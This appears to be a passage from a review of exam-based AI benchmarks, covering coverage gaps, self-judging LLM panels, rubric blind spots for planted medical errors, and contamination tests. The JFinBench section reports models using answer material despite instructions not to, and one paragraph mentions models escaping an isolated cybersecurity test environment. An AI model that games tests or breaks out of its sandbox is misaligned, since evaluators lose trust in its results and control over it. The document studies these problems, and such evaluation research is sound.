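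Li and colleagues state that these tasks do not reproduce the vocal, gestural or interactive conditions of an interview. If two candidates teach from the same script, a judge who reads only the script must give them the same mark, even if one speaks clearly and notices when the class is lost while the other mumbles at the blackboard. An examiner in the room would give them very different marks. A reader who sees only a score of 88.9% for "teaching demonstration" could easily take it for evidence about teaching in front of people.

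### Two averages

EDU 1.0 has a plain average and a balanced one, which gives each country a third of the weight. Written tasks make up 11.4% of the plain average and 33.3% of the balanced one, where a single American written task counts as much as 31 Chinese closed questions.

The official Chinese exam supports giving written work more weight. Its closed questions are worth two to five points each and its written tasks eight to 70, so a few written answers can account for more than half the marks on a paper. But weighting can't make up for missing tasks. India has no written tasks, so its closed questions receive its entire third of the weight.

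The choice of average hardly matters for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 96.3% on the plain average and 96.5% on the balanced one. The much smaller Gemma 4 E2B rises from 60.4% to 66.2%. The choice also reverses the order of Gemma 4 12B and 26B. The published averages imply that the 12B model led by about 15 points on written tasks, while the 26B model led by 7.0 points on the Indian questions. Those differences are more useful than either average for choosing between the two.

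### Judges that are also contestants

A panel of language models marked the written tasks. Li and colleagues name only two judges, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 397B, and report how well a two-judge panel agreed with experts. One table caption mentions three judges, but this is probably an error.

Both judges are also among the models tested, and 14 of the 36 configurations come from the Qwen or Kimi families. The panel's marks agreed well with those of three education experts on 500 written answers, with a rank correlation of 0.864, but this doesn't rule out a small bias towards particular models. If Qwen3.5 397B marked its own answers 6 points too high and Kimi marked them fairly, the average of their marks would be 3 points too high. This would add 1 point to Qwen's balanced score and about 0.3 to its plain score. Qwen's published balanced score is 94.4%, 1 point above Claude Opus 4.6, so a bias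 of this size could account for the whole lead.

The panel may also be generous to fluent answers in general. The published averages imply that Gemma 4 E2B scored about 82% on written tasks but only about 58% on closed questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 96% on both, so the gap between the two models was far smaller on written work. Partial credit could also explain this, since a partly correct essay earns some marks and a wrong answer to a closed question earns none. The panel also gave some models low marks. By the same calculation, Phi-3.5 Vision got only about 55% on written tasks.

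### A ceiling and a harder subset

A test has a *ceiling effect* when so many test-takers score close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. On the American part of EDU 1.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 97.7%, and the next four configurations are within 4.0 points of it. On the interview tasks, the best proprietary model, the best large open model and the best model that runs on a single accelerator all score between 96.5% and 97.4%.

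The demonstration lessons are more puzzling because the same three models score between 88.5% and 88.9%, even though the experts who read the answers reported that the answers differed in substance. The scores also leave room for a better lesson to earn more. Li and colleagues suggest that the similar scores may reflect both the fluency of current models and a tendency of rubric-based judges to reward well-formed answers. Teachers could test this by ranking the three models' lessons without seeing the marks. If they consistently preferred one model's lessons, the rubric or the judges would be missing a difference that teachers can see.

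To separate the models again, the researchers built a harder subset of 1,050 questions. It includes every question the overall leader answered incorrectly and a sample of those missed by the other two of the three leading systems. On this subset, the range of scores among leading models grew from 12.6 points to 37.1, and their order changed.

EDU 1.0's method of choosing questions could change the models' order even if the full set had ranked them correctly. Suppose that on 100 questions the leader makes three errors and a rival makes five, and that both get one of the same questions wrong. A subset contains the three questions the leader got wrong and one that only the rival got wrong. The leader gets one of these four questions right and the rival gets two, so the weaker model comes out ahead. In EDU 1.0, the leader's errors probably make up around 300 of the 1,050 questions. Models whose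 errors played no part in the selection have an advantage, so the subset is better for comparing those models with one another than for comparing them with the leader.

Selecting questions that models got wrong also concentrates any mistakes in the answer key, because a strong model will often be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is incorrect. Experts provided a verdict and explanation for each question, which reduced this risk. The harder subset still comes from the same exams, so it tests the same subjects and adds no new kind of task.

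### Physical skills on video

Some exams test skills that a written answer cannot show. *SiMing-Bench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 exam videos of medical students from three hospitals. Each student performs cardiopulmonary resuscitation, operates a defibrillator and ventilates a patient simulator with a bag and mask. The rubrics, which physicians wrote for real examinations, have 19, 9 and 5 steps for the three skills. Two physicians marked every step of every video, and 12 models then did the same.

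| Marker | Correlation for the total mark | Kappa for individual steps |
|---|---|---|
| One physician against the other | 0.871 | 0.732 |
| Best model against the physicians' agreed marks | 0.158 (GPT-4o) | 0.048 (GPT-5.2) |

Even the best model's marks for individual steps were almost useless, because their kappa was close to zero. GPT-4o had the best correlation for the total mark, but its kappa for the steps was exactly zero.

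The models' difficulty may come partly from the frames they received. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each received 50 still frames from videos that last 169 seconds on average, or one frame every 3.4 seconds. At the usual rate of 100 to 120 chest compressions a minute, about six compressions occur between frames. The instructions also required a zero for any step the models could not confirm. But Doubao 1.6 Vision received 240 frames and did no better. Even when the researchers cut each video into one clip per step, so that models did not have to find the right moment, the highest kappa was only 0.075.

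The models in the study date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may do better. But even a perfect result would fill only part of the gap, because the models judge somebody else's resuscitation, which tests the examiner's skill and not the candidate's. A good result could help a hospital decide whether to let a model give students feedback, but it wouldn't show whether a robot running the same model could keep a patient alive.

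### Errors that no criterion mentions

A benchmark may have the right subjects and formats and still miss mistakes in the answers. To test this, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had OpenAI's o3 answer medical questions, then had another model insert a single clinical error and otherwise change as little as possible. In one pair, about a child's ear infection, the original answer suggested pain relief "like acetaminophen or ibuprofen", and the altered version suggested aspirin, which can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition, in children. A judge model marked each version separately under the benchmark's own rubric.

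The researchers used 13 types of error. To check whether the errors mattered, 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of the reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the original answer got the higher mark in only 31.1% of 1,921 pairs. The two marks were equal in 57.7%, and the answer with the error got the higher mark in 11.2%. Results varied greatly between types of error, as this selection shows:

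| Planted error | Original marked higher | Same mark | Flawed answer marked higher | No specific criterion on the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait in an urgent case | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 45% |
| Drug unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 47% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% | 41% |
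| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 88% |

A threshold here is a number that triggers or guides treatment, such as a blood pressure target. The judge scored the original answer higher in 15.8% of these pairs and the flawed answer higher in 12.3%, so most of the cases where it seemed to catch the flaw were probably noise. When the researchers had the same judge mark all the HealthBench pairs again, about 13% of the outcomes changed.

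Wrong doses and wrong thresholds were among the errors detected least often, and every reviewer said that these errors could change the patient's care, although there were only nine pairs of each type.

The last column explains much of the pattern. A physician writing a rubric for a patient with chest pain will think to require advice to go to hospital, but can't foresee every number an answer might contain or every study a model might invent. Missing criteria don't explain all of it, though. A relevant criterion existed for about two thirds of the missing steps and safeguards, yet the original answer scored higher in only a third of those pairs. In the others, either the judge overlooked the omission or the rest of the answer still met the criterion as written.

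### Specific and broad criteria

The obvious remedy is to add criteria, but someone has to decide how specific to make them. For advice about painkillers, a specific criterion might be "states that the maximum dose of paracetamol is 4 g in 24 hours". A judge needs no medical knowledge to apply it, but it does not cover errors in the dose of ibuprofen. A broad criterion such as "contains no dosing errors" covers both drugs, but the judge has to know the correct doses.

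Farrow and colleagues measured this trade-off on another dataset, which pairs correct answers to medical questions with false ones. They calculated how often the correct answer got the higher mark, counting a tie as half, so that guessing would give 0.50. These are the results for the 195 most difficult pairs:

| Judge | 12 broad criteria | Specific criteria, about 29 per question |
|---|---|---|
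| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

With broad criteria, the result depended heavily on the judge, and the weakest judge preferred the false answers. With specific criteria, the three judges gave similar results. The comparison favors specific criteria, because the model that wrote them had seen the research abstracts that the correct answers came from. An exam board has a similar advantage when it writes a mark scheme for its own question, but a benchmark builder writing criteria for an open-ended conversation usually doesn't.

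Adding criteria does not help unless they concern the right facts. On HealthBench, questions with more criteria produced fewer ties, but the original answer did not win more reliably. The extra criteria broke some ties in its favor and others against it.

The researchers also tried broad criteria that each named a type of error, but naming an error does not give the judge the knowledge to recognise it. The criterion for invented evidence caught 90.6% of the planted cases, but when the researchers replaced invented studies with real ones published after 2024, the judge called 29 of 30 fabricated. It made the same mistake with eight of ten older studies. The criterion for wrong thresholds caught only 16.7% of the planted cases.

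Checking facts by web search worked better but raised many false alarms. For 380 pairs with tied marks, the researchers had GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims and search the web for each one. It picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, or about 78% of all the pairs. It also found the original wording unsupported in 55.3%. Some of those original claims may have been wrong, since nobody had checked o3's answers.

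### From benchmark rubrics to official ones

Physicians or language models wrote these rubrics for benchmarks, and no exam board used them to mark candidates, so the detection rates do not transfer to official exams. An answer to a two-mark question about photosynthesis has far less room for unexpected errors than advice to a worried patient. Human examiners may also lower a mark for a dangerous statement that the mark scheme doesn't mention, especially where they assign one level to the whole answer.

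Points-based marking has the same underlying problem, because an answer can meet every criterion and still contain an error. A candidate who names both oxygen and photosynthesis, but adds that plants do this mainly at night, still meets both criteria. An exam board can prevent this by telling examiners to withhold a mark when an answer contradicts itself, but the judge model will still award both marks if the published scheme omits that instruction.

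Official rubrics could miss more when a model takes the exam than when a person does, partly because models can write longer answers. A candidate with ten minutes left writes a paragraph, whereas a model can add unrequested dosages, dates and references, each of which may be wrong. Farrow and colleagues found that errors in longer answers were somewhat less likely to lower the mark, though the correlation was weak.

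The second is that exam boards learn about errors from the ones human candidates make. They can use the mistakes recorded in this year's examiners' report when they write the next mark scheme. Few law students invent an entire statute, so a bar examiner has little reason to write a criterion against it, but NitiBench+ found that some models often invent entire statutes.

A benchmark builder can measure the problem for a particular exam with little effort. Lin's judges gave the official answers to Taiwanese exam questions an average of 99% of the marks, which shows that good answers score well under the rubrics. The builder could then plant one serious error in each official answer and have the answers marked again. If a wrong date in a history answer or a reversed sign in a physics solution loses no marks, the builder will know which criteria to add before testing any model.

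### Why narrow confidence intervals don't help

Li and colleagues report a balanced score of 96.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a 95% confidence interval from 96.2% to 96.8%. They obtained the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of the benchmark's questions and calculating the score for each. It therefore estimates how much the score would vary with a different set of questions from the same exams. It does not include disagreement between the judges, whose marks the researchers averaged before sampling.

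The question pool contains no Indian essay questions, so no sample can include one. Sampling cannot make up for missing criteria either. If nothing in a rubric penalises a wrong dose, an answer that gives one loses no marks for it in any sample. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score "while systematically under-covering the target construct".

The uncertainty from missing coverage can be much larger than the interval. Suppose an exam reaches 60% of what a teacher needs to be able to do, and a model scores 96.5% on that part. Its score for the whole ability would be

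0.60 × 96.5 + 0.40 × (score on the missing part)

The result would be 93.9% if the model scored 90% on the missing part, and 77.9% if it scored 50%. With no information about the missing part, the result could be anywhere from 57.9% to 97.9%. Testing four times as many questions from the same exams would roughly halve the width of the confidence interval, but would not narrow this range.

Random sampling of questions is also an idealisation. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or taking what was easy to get. Benchmarks made from official exams often do the same, because builders can use only what boards publish, and closed questions with a key are the easiest to process. To narrow the wider range, a builder has to collect evidence from the missing part, even if only a little. Fifty lesson plans for Indian classrooms,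 marked by Indian teachers, would narrow the range more than another 5,000 multiple-choice questions.

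## Exam dates, training cutoffs and the routes by which exams reach training data

Even for the skills an exam tests, a model's mark is little evidence of ability if the questions were in its training data. Exam boards publish papers for students to practise on, and AI developers collect training text from many of the websites that host them. Outsiders can rarely search that text, so benchmark builders often choose an exam that candidates sat after the model's training cutoff. How well this guards against prior exposure depends on what exam material leaked and when.

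### What can leak

Take the two-mark question about the gas that plants give off in sunlight. During training, a model could meet:

- the question paper, which has the wording but no answer
- the answer key or mark scheme, with one mark each for "oxygen" and "photosynthesis"
- the examiners' report, which might warn that many candidates wrote "carbon dioxide"
- a model answer or marked sample, with a phrasing that earned both marks
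- a tutoring site's worked solution
- a translation, which a search for the English wording would miss
- a benchmark file that pairs the question with its answer
- a stack of earlier papers, in which photosynthesis comes up nearly every year

Tutoring companies are one route by which exam answers could reach training data. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) uses six Japanese finance and accounting exams, and takes the answers for two of them from a preparatory school's bulletins. A model could therefore learn the answers the benchmark uses for those two exams without training on any document from the exam board.

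Exam questions and answers also reach training data through the benchmarks themselves. Sugiura and colleagues offer some of their questions and answers for download. Where copyright is a problem, they leave the answer fields empty and supply instructions for rebuilding them from the original PDFs. As a side effect, anyone who copies the dataset into a training collection doesn't get those answers from it.

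### Seeing the paper and learning its style

A model trained on many earlier exam papers may do well on a new one without having seen any of its questions. Lei and colleagues trained such a model, WQX-20B, for China's university entrance exam. They gathered more than 25 million exam questions from websites and books, kept 17.5 million after removing duplicates, and trained the model on the resulting set twice. On one of the new 2024 papers, WQX-20B scored 468.5 out of 750 in the subjects that science candidates take, compared with 467 for GPT-4o. On another, it scored 23.5 points lower than GPT-4o.

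Chinese teenagers also prepare by practising on old papers, so it would be odd to call WQX-20B's training cheating. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that earlier access to exam material counts as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score without using the ability claimed. Practice on old papers is legitimate preparation if the claim is that WQX-20B could earn about 468 points in this exam. But the score is weak evidence that WQX-20B knows as much science as GPT-4o, because WQX-20B had trained for exactly this kind of paper.

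WQX-20B also scored 84.94% on GaokaoBench, a benchmark of earlier papers from the same exam. Lei and colleagues say they removed duplicates from the training questions but don't mention removing those papers. The model may therefore have seen many of the GaokaoBench questions and their answers, which would make the score a poor guide even to how it would do on the next exam.

Some exam marks test memorisation. The Chinese papers, for example, ask candidates to write out lines from famous works. WQX-20B got all six marks for this on each paper, while GPT-4o got two on one and four on the other. Candidates have to learn the lines by heart too, so it is fair for a model to have seen them in training.

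Other habits are never legitimate, such as answering "true, true, false, false" to every Vietnamese true/false question. Nguyen and colleagues found that this beat random guessing on 18 of 20 exam papers, even though they chose the pattern for each paper using only the other 19. A model that learned this habit from old answer keys would gain marks on a new biology paper even if it had learned no biology.

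A rough test is whether what the model learned would be useful to somebody who never sits the exam. Such a person could use knowledge of how to set out a chemistry calculation, but would have no use for knowing that the first statement in a Vietnamese mathematics question is usually true.

Marking standards are harder to classify. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used physicians' rubrics from HealthBench as patterns for new rubrics, then rewarded a small model for meeting the new rubrics in about 2,000 other medical conversations. They kept HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations out of this process, yet the model's score on them rose from 7.0 to 27.5. With about 28,000 training conversations, it reached 37.3.

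Some of this is better advice. The score on conversations about emergency referrals, for example, rose from 9.3 to 51.6 in the larger version. But while completeness rose from 0.8 to 48.9, accuracy rose only from 24.1 to 38.1, and communication quality fell from 57.5 to 42.1. The model had mostly learned to include more of the points that physicians list in rubrics. A developer could train a model in the same way on ten years of an exam board's mark schemes, and the next paper's questions would still be new to it.

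### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to which precautions fail to stop it.

| Type | What the model has met | Example from an exam | Does a recent paper prevent it? | Does a private paper prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question, in any form | Last year's paper and key | Yes, if all training ended first | Yes |
| Derivative | The material behind the question | The court case that an examiner turned into a problem | Only if the material is new too | No |
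| Temporal | What happened after the examiner wrote the question | A 2023 question about where inflation is heading | Usually | No |
| Distributional | The recurring pattern | Ten years of similar calculations | No | No |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A solution on a website | No | Only if no answer is within the model's reach |

They class contamination as direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it, and as derivative otherwise. Translated and reworded questions therefore count as direct. They cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a model with 13 billion parameters to GPT-4's level, although a search for matching strings of words would have missed the overlap.

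Even if the benchmark had been kept private, a model could have seen a court decision that was already public. If an examiner bases a problem on that decision, the model may recall the outcome without analysing the facts. In school exams, exposure to the source is often harmless, because a biology exam, for example, is supposed to test what the textbook says.

The taxonomy's main claim is that a private test set blocks only the direct route into training data. Builders of benchmarks based on official exams usually can't use even that protection, because the exam board publishes the exam paper. They have to rely instead on the exam's date being later than the model's training cutoff.

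### The recency argument

The case for trusting a recent exam has four premises:

1. The paper did not exist before its date.
2. All of the model's training, including later fine-tuning, ended before that date.
3. The model could not search the web during the test.
4. The questions do not closely copy older ones.

If all four hold, the model can't have seen the paper and gains little from having seen similar ones. It may still know the source material, as in the example of the court case.

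The first premise is strong for an exam like China's, whose setters write new questions in a sealed environment. It is weaker where a board draws questions from a pool, as the CFA Institute does, because earlier candidates may have described them online. It is also weaker for JFinBench's exam for bank-counter staff, which candidates take on a computer with no fixed exam day. Sugiura and colleagues used questions published in May 2026, but the publication date doesn't show when a candidate first saw them.

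The second premise causes the most trouble. Developers first train a model on a very large general collection of text, then fine-tune it with further examples and rewards. A stated training cutoff may describe only the general collection. Suppose a model and a chemistry exam have these dates in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The model's stated training cutoff |
| 12 May | Candidates sit the exam |
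| 14 May | A tutoring site posts worked solutions |
| 1 June | The board publishes the paper |
| 20 August | The board publishes the mark scheme |
| 10 September | The developer finishes fine-tuning |
| 25 September | The developer releases the model |
| 5 November | The developer updates the model without changing its name |
| 20 November | Researchers run the benchmark |

The researchers could truthfully report that the exam took place six weeks after the cutoff, even though the fine-tuning data could include the paper, the solutions and the mark scheme. The developer could also have added them in the November update. If fine-tuning had ended in July, with no later update, the model could have seen the questions and the tutoring site's answers but not the board's mark scheme. The relevant date is when all training ended for the exact version the researchers tested.

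A model's release date can show that an exam wasn't in its training data, even when its training cutoff can't. Once a developer uploads a model's weights, that copy doesn't change, so it can't have been trained on an exam held later. The release date is less conclusive for a closed model, because the developer can replace the model running on its servers.

The third premise is easier to check, because Sugiura and colleagues gave the models no tools in their main test. In a second test, the models could use a terminal and the web but were told not to consult answer keys. Scores rose by up to 29.9 points, and four models whose behaviour the researchers examined used the web in 56 to 66% of tasks. Much of this web use was legitimate research, since the site they visited most was the Japanese government's database of statutes.

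Angulo and colleagues don't accept an instruction as a safeguard, because it works only if the model follows it. Sugiura and colleagues also had a language model review the full record of every attempt. In the set-up common to all 12 models, it found that 8 of 11,556 attempts had used answer material, and the researchers scored those attempts zero. The reviewing model may have missed some, but it would have had to miss hundreds to change the results much.

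Answers can also be inside the test environment. The PDFs for the bank-counter exam print the model answer after each question, so an agent that could open the source file could find the answers without using the web. In rare cases, a model may also break out of the test environment. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, though accounts differ on whether the break-out itself gave them access to an answer key.

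Dates can't show that a model hasn't trained on similar questions. Exam boards deliberately keep their papers similar from year to year so that candidates know what to expect and standards stay comparable. If a chemistry paper asks every year for the mass of a product, and only the substances and numbers change, a model may have learned the procedure from dozens of near copies. Its score can still support a claim about routine exam chemistry, but not one about reasoning through unfamiliar problems, however recent the paper is.

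### Four designs compared

| Benchmark | Main protection against direct exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GAOKAO-Eval (2024) | Developers released the models before the exam | It can't test later models on the same paper |
| JFinBench (2026) | The exams took place after every stated cutoff | Most of the models have no stated cutoff |
| Polish history exams (2023–2025) | None | All the papers and answers are online |
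| Thai bar study (2026) | Examiners wrote new questions | There are only three questions |

GAOKAO-Eval restricted its open models to those released before 6 June 2024. Zhipu AI uploaded GLM-4 9B just in time, on 4 June. The paper made an exception for one closed model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released on 13 May. Its table of upload dates omits WQX-20B, whose date matters most because its training data consisted largely of exam questions.

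This design was sound, but its results cover models that are now long out of date. Newer models may have trained on the 2024 papers, so to repeat the test, researchers would need the next exam and the models available just before it.

JFinBench also relies on new exams and uses a coding agent to reduce the work of adding them. The agent converts each exam into separate questions, and a person checks every one against the original page, which takes about two hours per exam. The first edition has 321 questions from exams held or published between May and August 2026.

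Only three of the 12 models have a stated training cutoff, and all six exams postdate those cutoffs. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is 30 April 2026, 24 days before the first exams with a fixed date, and OpenAI released the model in September, after the last such exam. Only Kimi K2.6 of the 12 models came out before May. Sugiura and colleagues acknowledge that the dates don't rule out contamination, and that developers define cutoffs differently and may fine-tune on later data.

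Candidates sat the tax accountants' exam on 4–6 August, after the release of Kimi K2.6, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Fable 5 got the highest score, 79.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 73.7%. Unless Anthropic changed the model after August, it can't owe its lead to having seen the paper. None of the open models reached 50%, so none of them can have memorised most of the answers.

The Polish benchmark has no such protection. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the history papers that Polish school leavers sat in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 96.6%, compared with 44.1% for the human candidates. They say they can't rule out contamination, but give two reasons to doubt that it explains the results.

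The 2023 exam paper has been online the longest, yet scores vary only modestly between years. This is some evidence against a large effect from exams appearing in training data, but models that average above 90% have little room to do better on the older paper. The newer papers may have reached training data too, since even the 2025 one was online before the newest models came out in 2026.

They also argue that the models did worst on questions about specifically Polish matters, especially the communist period, which memorisation would not predict. This argument is weak, because if a model had memorised 100 of the 112 questions, its failures would all be among the other 12, whatever their subject. The three hardest questions come from the 2024 and 2025 papers, as the 2023 paper's longer exposure would predict, but three questions are too few to show a pattern.

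In the Thai bar study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three examiners write new questions and reference answers before anyone answered, so no model could have seen them in advance. Eight models averaged 13.12 out of 30, slightly above the 12.04 averaged by the 42 human candidates, mostly law students. Thai legal essays may simply be hard for models, so these modest marks don't prove that high marks on public exams come from contamination.

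Even when exam questions are new, models may have trained on similar ones. The models beat the humans by 0.80 and 1.14 points out of 10 on the two questions that the researchers describe as rewarding more mechanical use of legal doctrine. They were 0.86 points behind on the question that depended on a finer distinction. Familiarity with standard problems could explain this result, but so could chance, because there were only three questions and a different examiner marked each.

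The researchers have since published the questions and reference answers. Other teams can now check the work, but models trained later may have seen the questions during training.

### Comparing old papers with new ones

If a model has memorised an old paper, it should do worse on a new one that it hasn't seen. The new paper may also be harder, so researchers need some way to allow for difficulty. The obvious choice is to subtract the change in the human candidates' marks:

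excess drop = (model's old mark − model's new mark) − (candidates' old mean − candidates' new mean)

If a model's mark falls from 9.4 to 8.5 while the candidates' mean falls from 6.6 to 6.0, the excess drop is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 points. A positive figure suggests that something other than difficulty raised the model's old mark or lowered its new one.

A model could score lower on a new exam paper than on an old one even if it had never seen the old one, so contamination is only one possible cause. The new paper may test a law or syllabus that changed after the model's training ended. JFinBench's prompts specify the date of the law that applies, but this doesn't help a model that never learned the new rule.

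With several subjects, researchers can fit a line instead of simply subtracting:

model's drop = a + b × candidates' drop

The intercept, a, is the drop we would expect in a subject where candidates found both papers equally hard. Nguyen and colleagues report this intercept for their Vietnamese benchmark, THPT-Ladder, based on a comparison of the 2025 papers with those the ministry released on 19 June 2026. Ten of the 11 subjects had papers from both years. The intercept was positive, as we would expect from contamination, but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

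They rightly treat this as a null result, not as proof that the models hadn't seen the 2025 papers. Ten subjects are too few for a precise estimate. If the excess drop varied between subjects with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, its average would have a standard error of 0.8/√10 = 0.25 points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.57 points. The test could easily miss an advantage of 0.4 points, which is more than one multiple-choice question on a Vietnamese paper.

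The strongest models also score so close to full marks that having seen an exam could raise their scores only slightly. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.64 out of 10 and got full marks on eight of the 18 papers for which the benchmark has every question. A model that gets 10 in both years shows no drop, whether it knew the material, remembered the 2025 answers or had seen both papers.

### A better control than the candidates

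Subtracting the candidates' drop makes sense only if a paper that is harder for people is also harder for models. Nguyen and colleagues found little sign of this when they ranked the 18 papers by the candidates' mean mark and by each model's mark. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.35, and none was statistically significant. The 2025 mathematics paper was the hardest for candidates, with a mean mark of 4.78, but Qwen3.5-27B got every question right.

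A poor control can hide contamination. In economics and law, the number of candidates with a perfect 10 fell from 1,451 in 2025 to two in 2026. Suppose the candidates' mean fell by 1.5 points, but the two papers were equally hard for a model that had gained 0.5 points in 2025 by memorising answers. The model's score would fall by 0.5 points, so its excess drop would be 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, and it would look uncontaminated. If the new paper had been easier for people but not for models, the same calculation could make an uncontaminated model look contaminated.

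Subtraction reduces the random variation in the estimate only when the correlation between the two drops is greater than

(spread of candidates' drops) / (2 × spread of model's drops)

When both vary equally, the correlation has to be above 0.5. Fitting a line is safer because b can shrink towards zero when the candidates' results carry no information. But a is then just the model's average drop, uncorrected for difficulty.

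The published correlations don't quite fit this calculation because they compare marks across different papers. Each candidate sits only four subjects, so the physics candidates are not the same group as the history candidates. Year-to-year changes within a subject might match better between candidates and models, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report that correlation.

A model frozen before both exams would be a better control. It can't have memorised either paper, so any change in its mark reflects a difference between the papers themselves. The calculation is the same, with the frozen model in place of the candidates:

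excess drop = (tested model's old mark − new mark) − (frozen model's old mark − new mark)

If a frozen model fell from 7.8 to 7.0 on the papers in the earlier example, the tested model's excess drop would be 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 points instead of 0.3.

The same papers also seem to be hard for different models. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5 come from different companies, but their marks put the 18 papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.86. Both may have been trained on the same 2025 papers, which could explain some of this agreement. A model frozen before those papers were released would not have this problem.

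Qwen2-72B, one of the models in GAOKAO-Eval, would be suitable for the Vietnamese exams because Alibaba uploaded it in May 2024, before either was held. It can't read images, but 555 of THPT-Ladder's 632 questions have no figure. For the Polish papers, researchers would need an older model, since all eight models in that study came out after the 2023 exam.

An old model is usually weaker, and it may lose more marks on a harder paper than a model near the top of the scale would. The comparison would then subtract too much and again hide contamination. Researchers could test several frozen models of different strengths to check whether the size of the drop depends on a model's mark. They would also have to run the saved weights on their own computers without web access, because a frozen model that looks up the old paper's answers no longer works as a control.

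## Testing for contamination when the training data are secret

When dates can't rule out exposure to an exam, the most direct way to look for it is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the questions. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) counts an MMLU question as contaminated if its similarity to a passage reaches 0.8. One question scored 0.93 against a passage that included the answer. Another matching page had the question without the options or answer, so a model could have learned only the question's wording from it.

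Outsiders can't search a proprietary model's secret training data for exact matches. Even where they can search the data, this method misses paraphrases. "Which gas do plants give off in sunlight?" and "Name the product of photosynthesis that escapes from a leaf" test the same fact but share no words. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that exact matching can also miss fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic variants.

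Researchers therefore rely on contamination probes. A probe's *detection rate* is the share of texts in the training data that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of texts not in the training data that it flags. With rates of 30% and 5%, a probe would flag 30 of 100 exams that were in the training data and five of 100 that weren't.

### Continuing a text from its opening

In a continuation probe, the researcher asks the model to continue a text from its opening and measures how much of the real continuation it reproduces. A common measure is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. If the original is "plants give off oxygen in sunlight" and the model writes "plants release oxygen in bright sunlight", the longest common subsequence is "plants oxygen in sunlight", which contains four of the original's six words.

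A long, exact continuation of distinctive text is good evidence of exposure, but not proof, because some texts are predictable. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as the alphabet and a list of American presidents with their terms of office. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), many of the passages that a small open model could complete word for word were software licences and other boilerplate.

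A null result is much weaker evidence, because models rarely memorize a text after seeing it once. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on passages from 2020, which the models had presumably seen, and passages from after their training. The probe did best with Llama 3.1 70B on Wikipedia articles, where it flagged 6.1% of the older passages and 2.8% of the newer ones. With most of the other models, it flagged almost nothing from either group.

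Pooling many texts makes contamination easier to detect. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tested whole datasets, using 100 documents from each, on 11 open models whose training data are known. The continuation probe scored a seen dataset higher than an unseen one about 73% of the time (an AUC of about 0.73), compared with 50% for guessing.

### An audit of two essay collections

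*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used a continuation probe to check for contamination in twelve models that marked 2,377 essays from two public collections. Essay-BR contains practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, with marks from the websites where students submitted them. ASAP contains English-language essays, each marked by two trained raters, and has been public since 2012. If the models had trained on the essays and their marks, their agreement with the human markers would be misleading.

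The audit had four steps:

1. Sunkavalli took 50 real essays from each collection and generated matching synthetic essays. These were newer than any judge's training data, so no judge could have seen them.
2. Each judge received the first 150 words of an essay and continued it, with the randomness of its output turned down to zero.
3. A program measured the overlap with the real continuation by longest common subsequence, adjusted for length.
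4. A judge was flagged for a collection if its overlap was more than three standard deviations above the level for the synthetic essays.

Sunkavalli fixed the flagging rule before collecting the data. The probe flagged none of the 22 combinations of eleven judges and two collections. The provider had withdrawn the twelfth judge, Claude Sonnet 4, before the audit, so nobody checked it. Essays needed at least 220 words to leave enough text to compare, which reduced the planned 2,200 probes to 1,936, an average of 88 per combination instead of 100.

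Sunkavalli reports that the audit detected no verbatim memorisation, but does not treat this as proof that the judges hadn't seen the essays, and calls continuation probes weak detectors. The audit could have missed contamination in several ways.

The probe didn't test whether a judge had learned something about the marks without memorising the essays. It could also miss a judge that had memorised only a few essays. Suppose the synthetic essays have an average overlap of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the rule sets the threshold for a judge's average three standard deviations higher, at 0.35. A judge that reproduced five of 50 essays perfectly and scored 0.20 on the rest would average 0.28 and pass.

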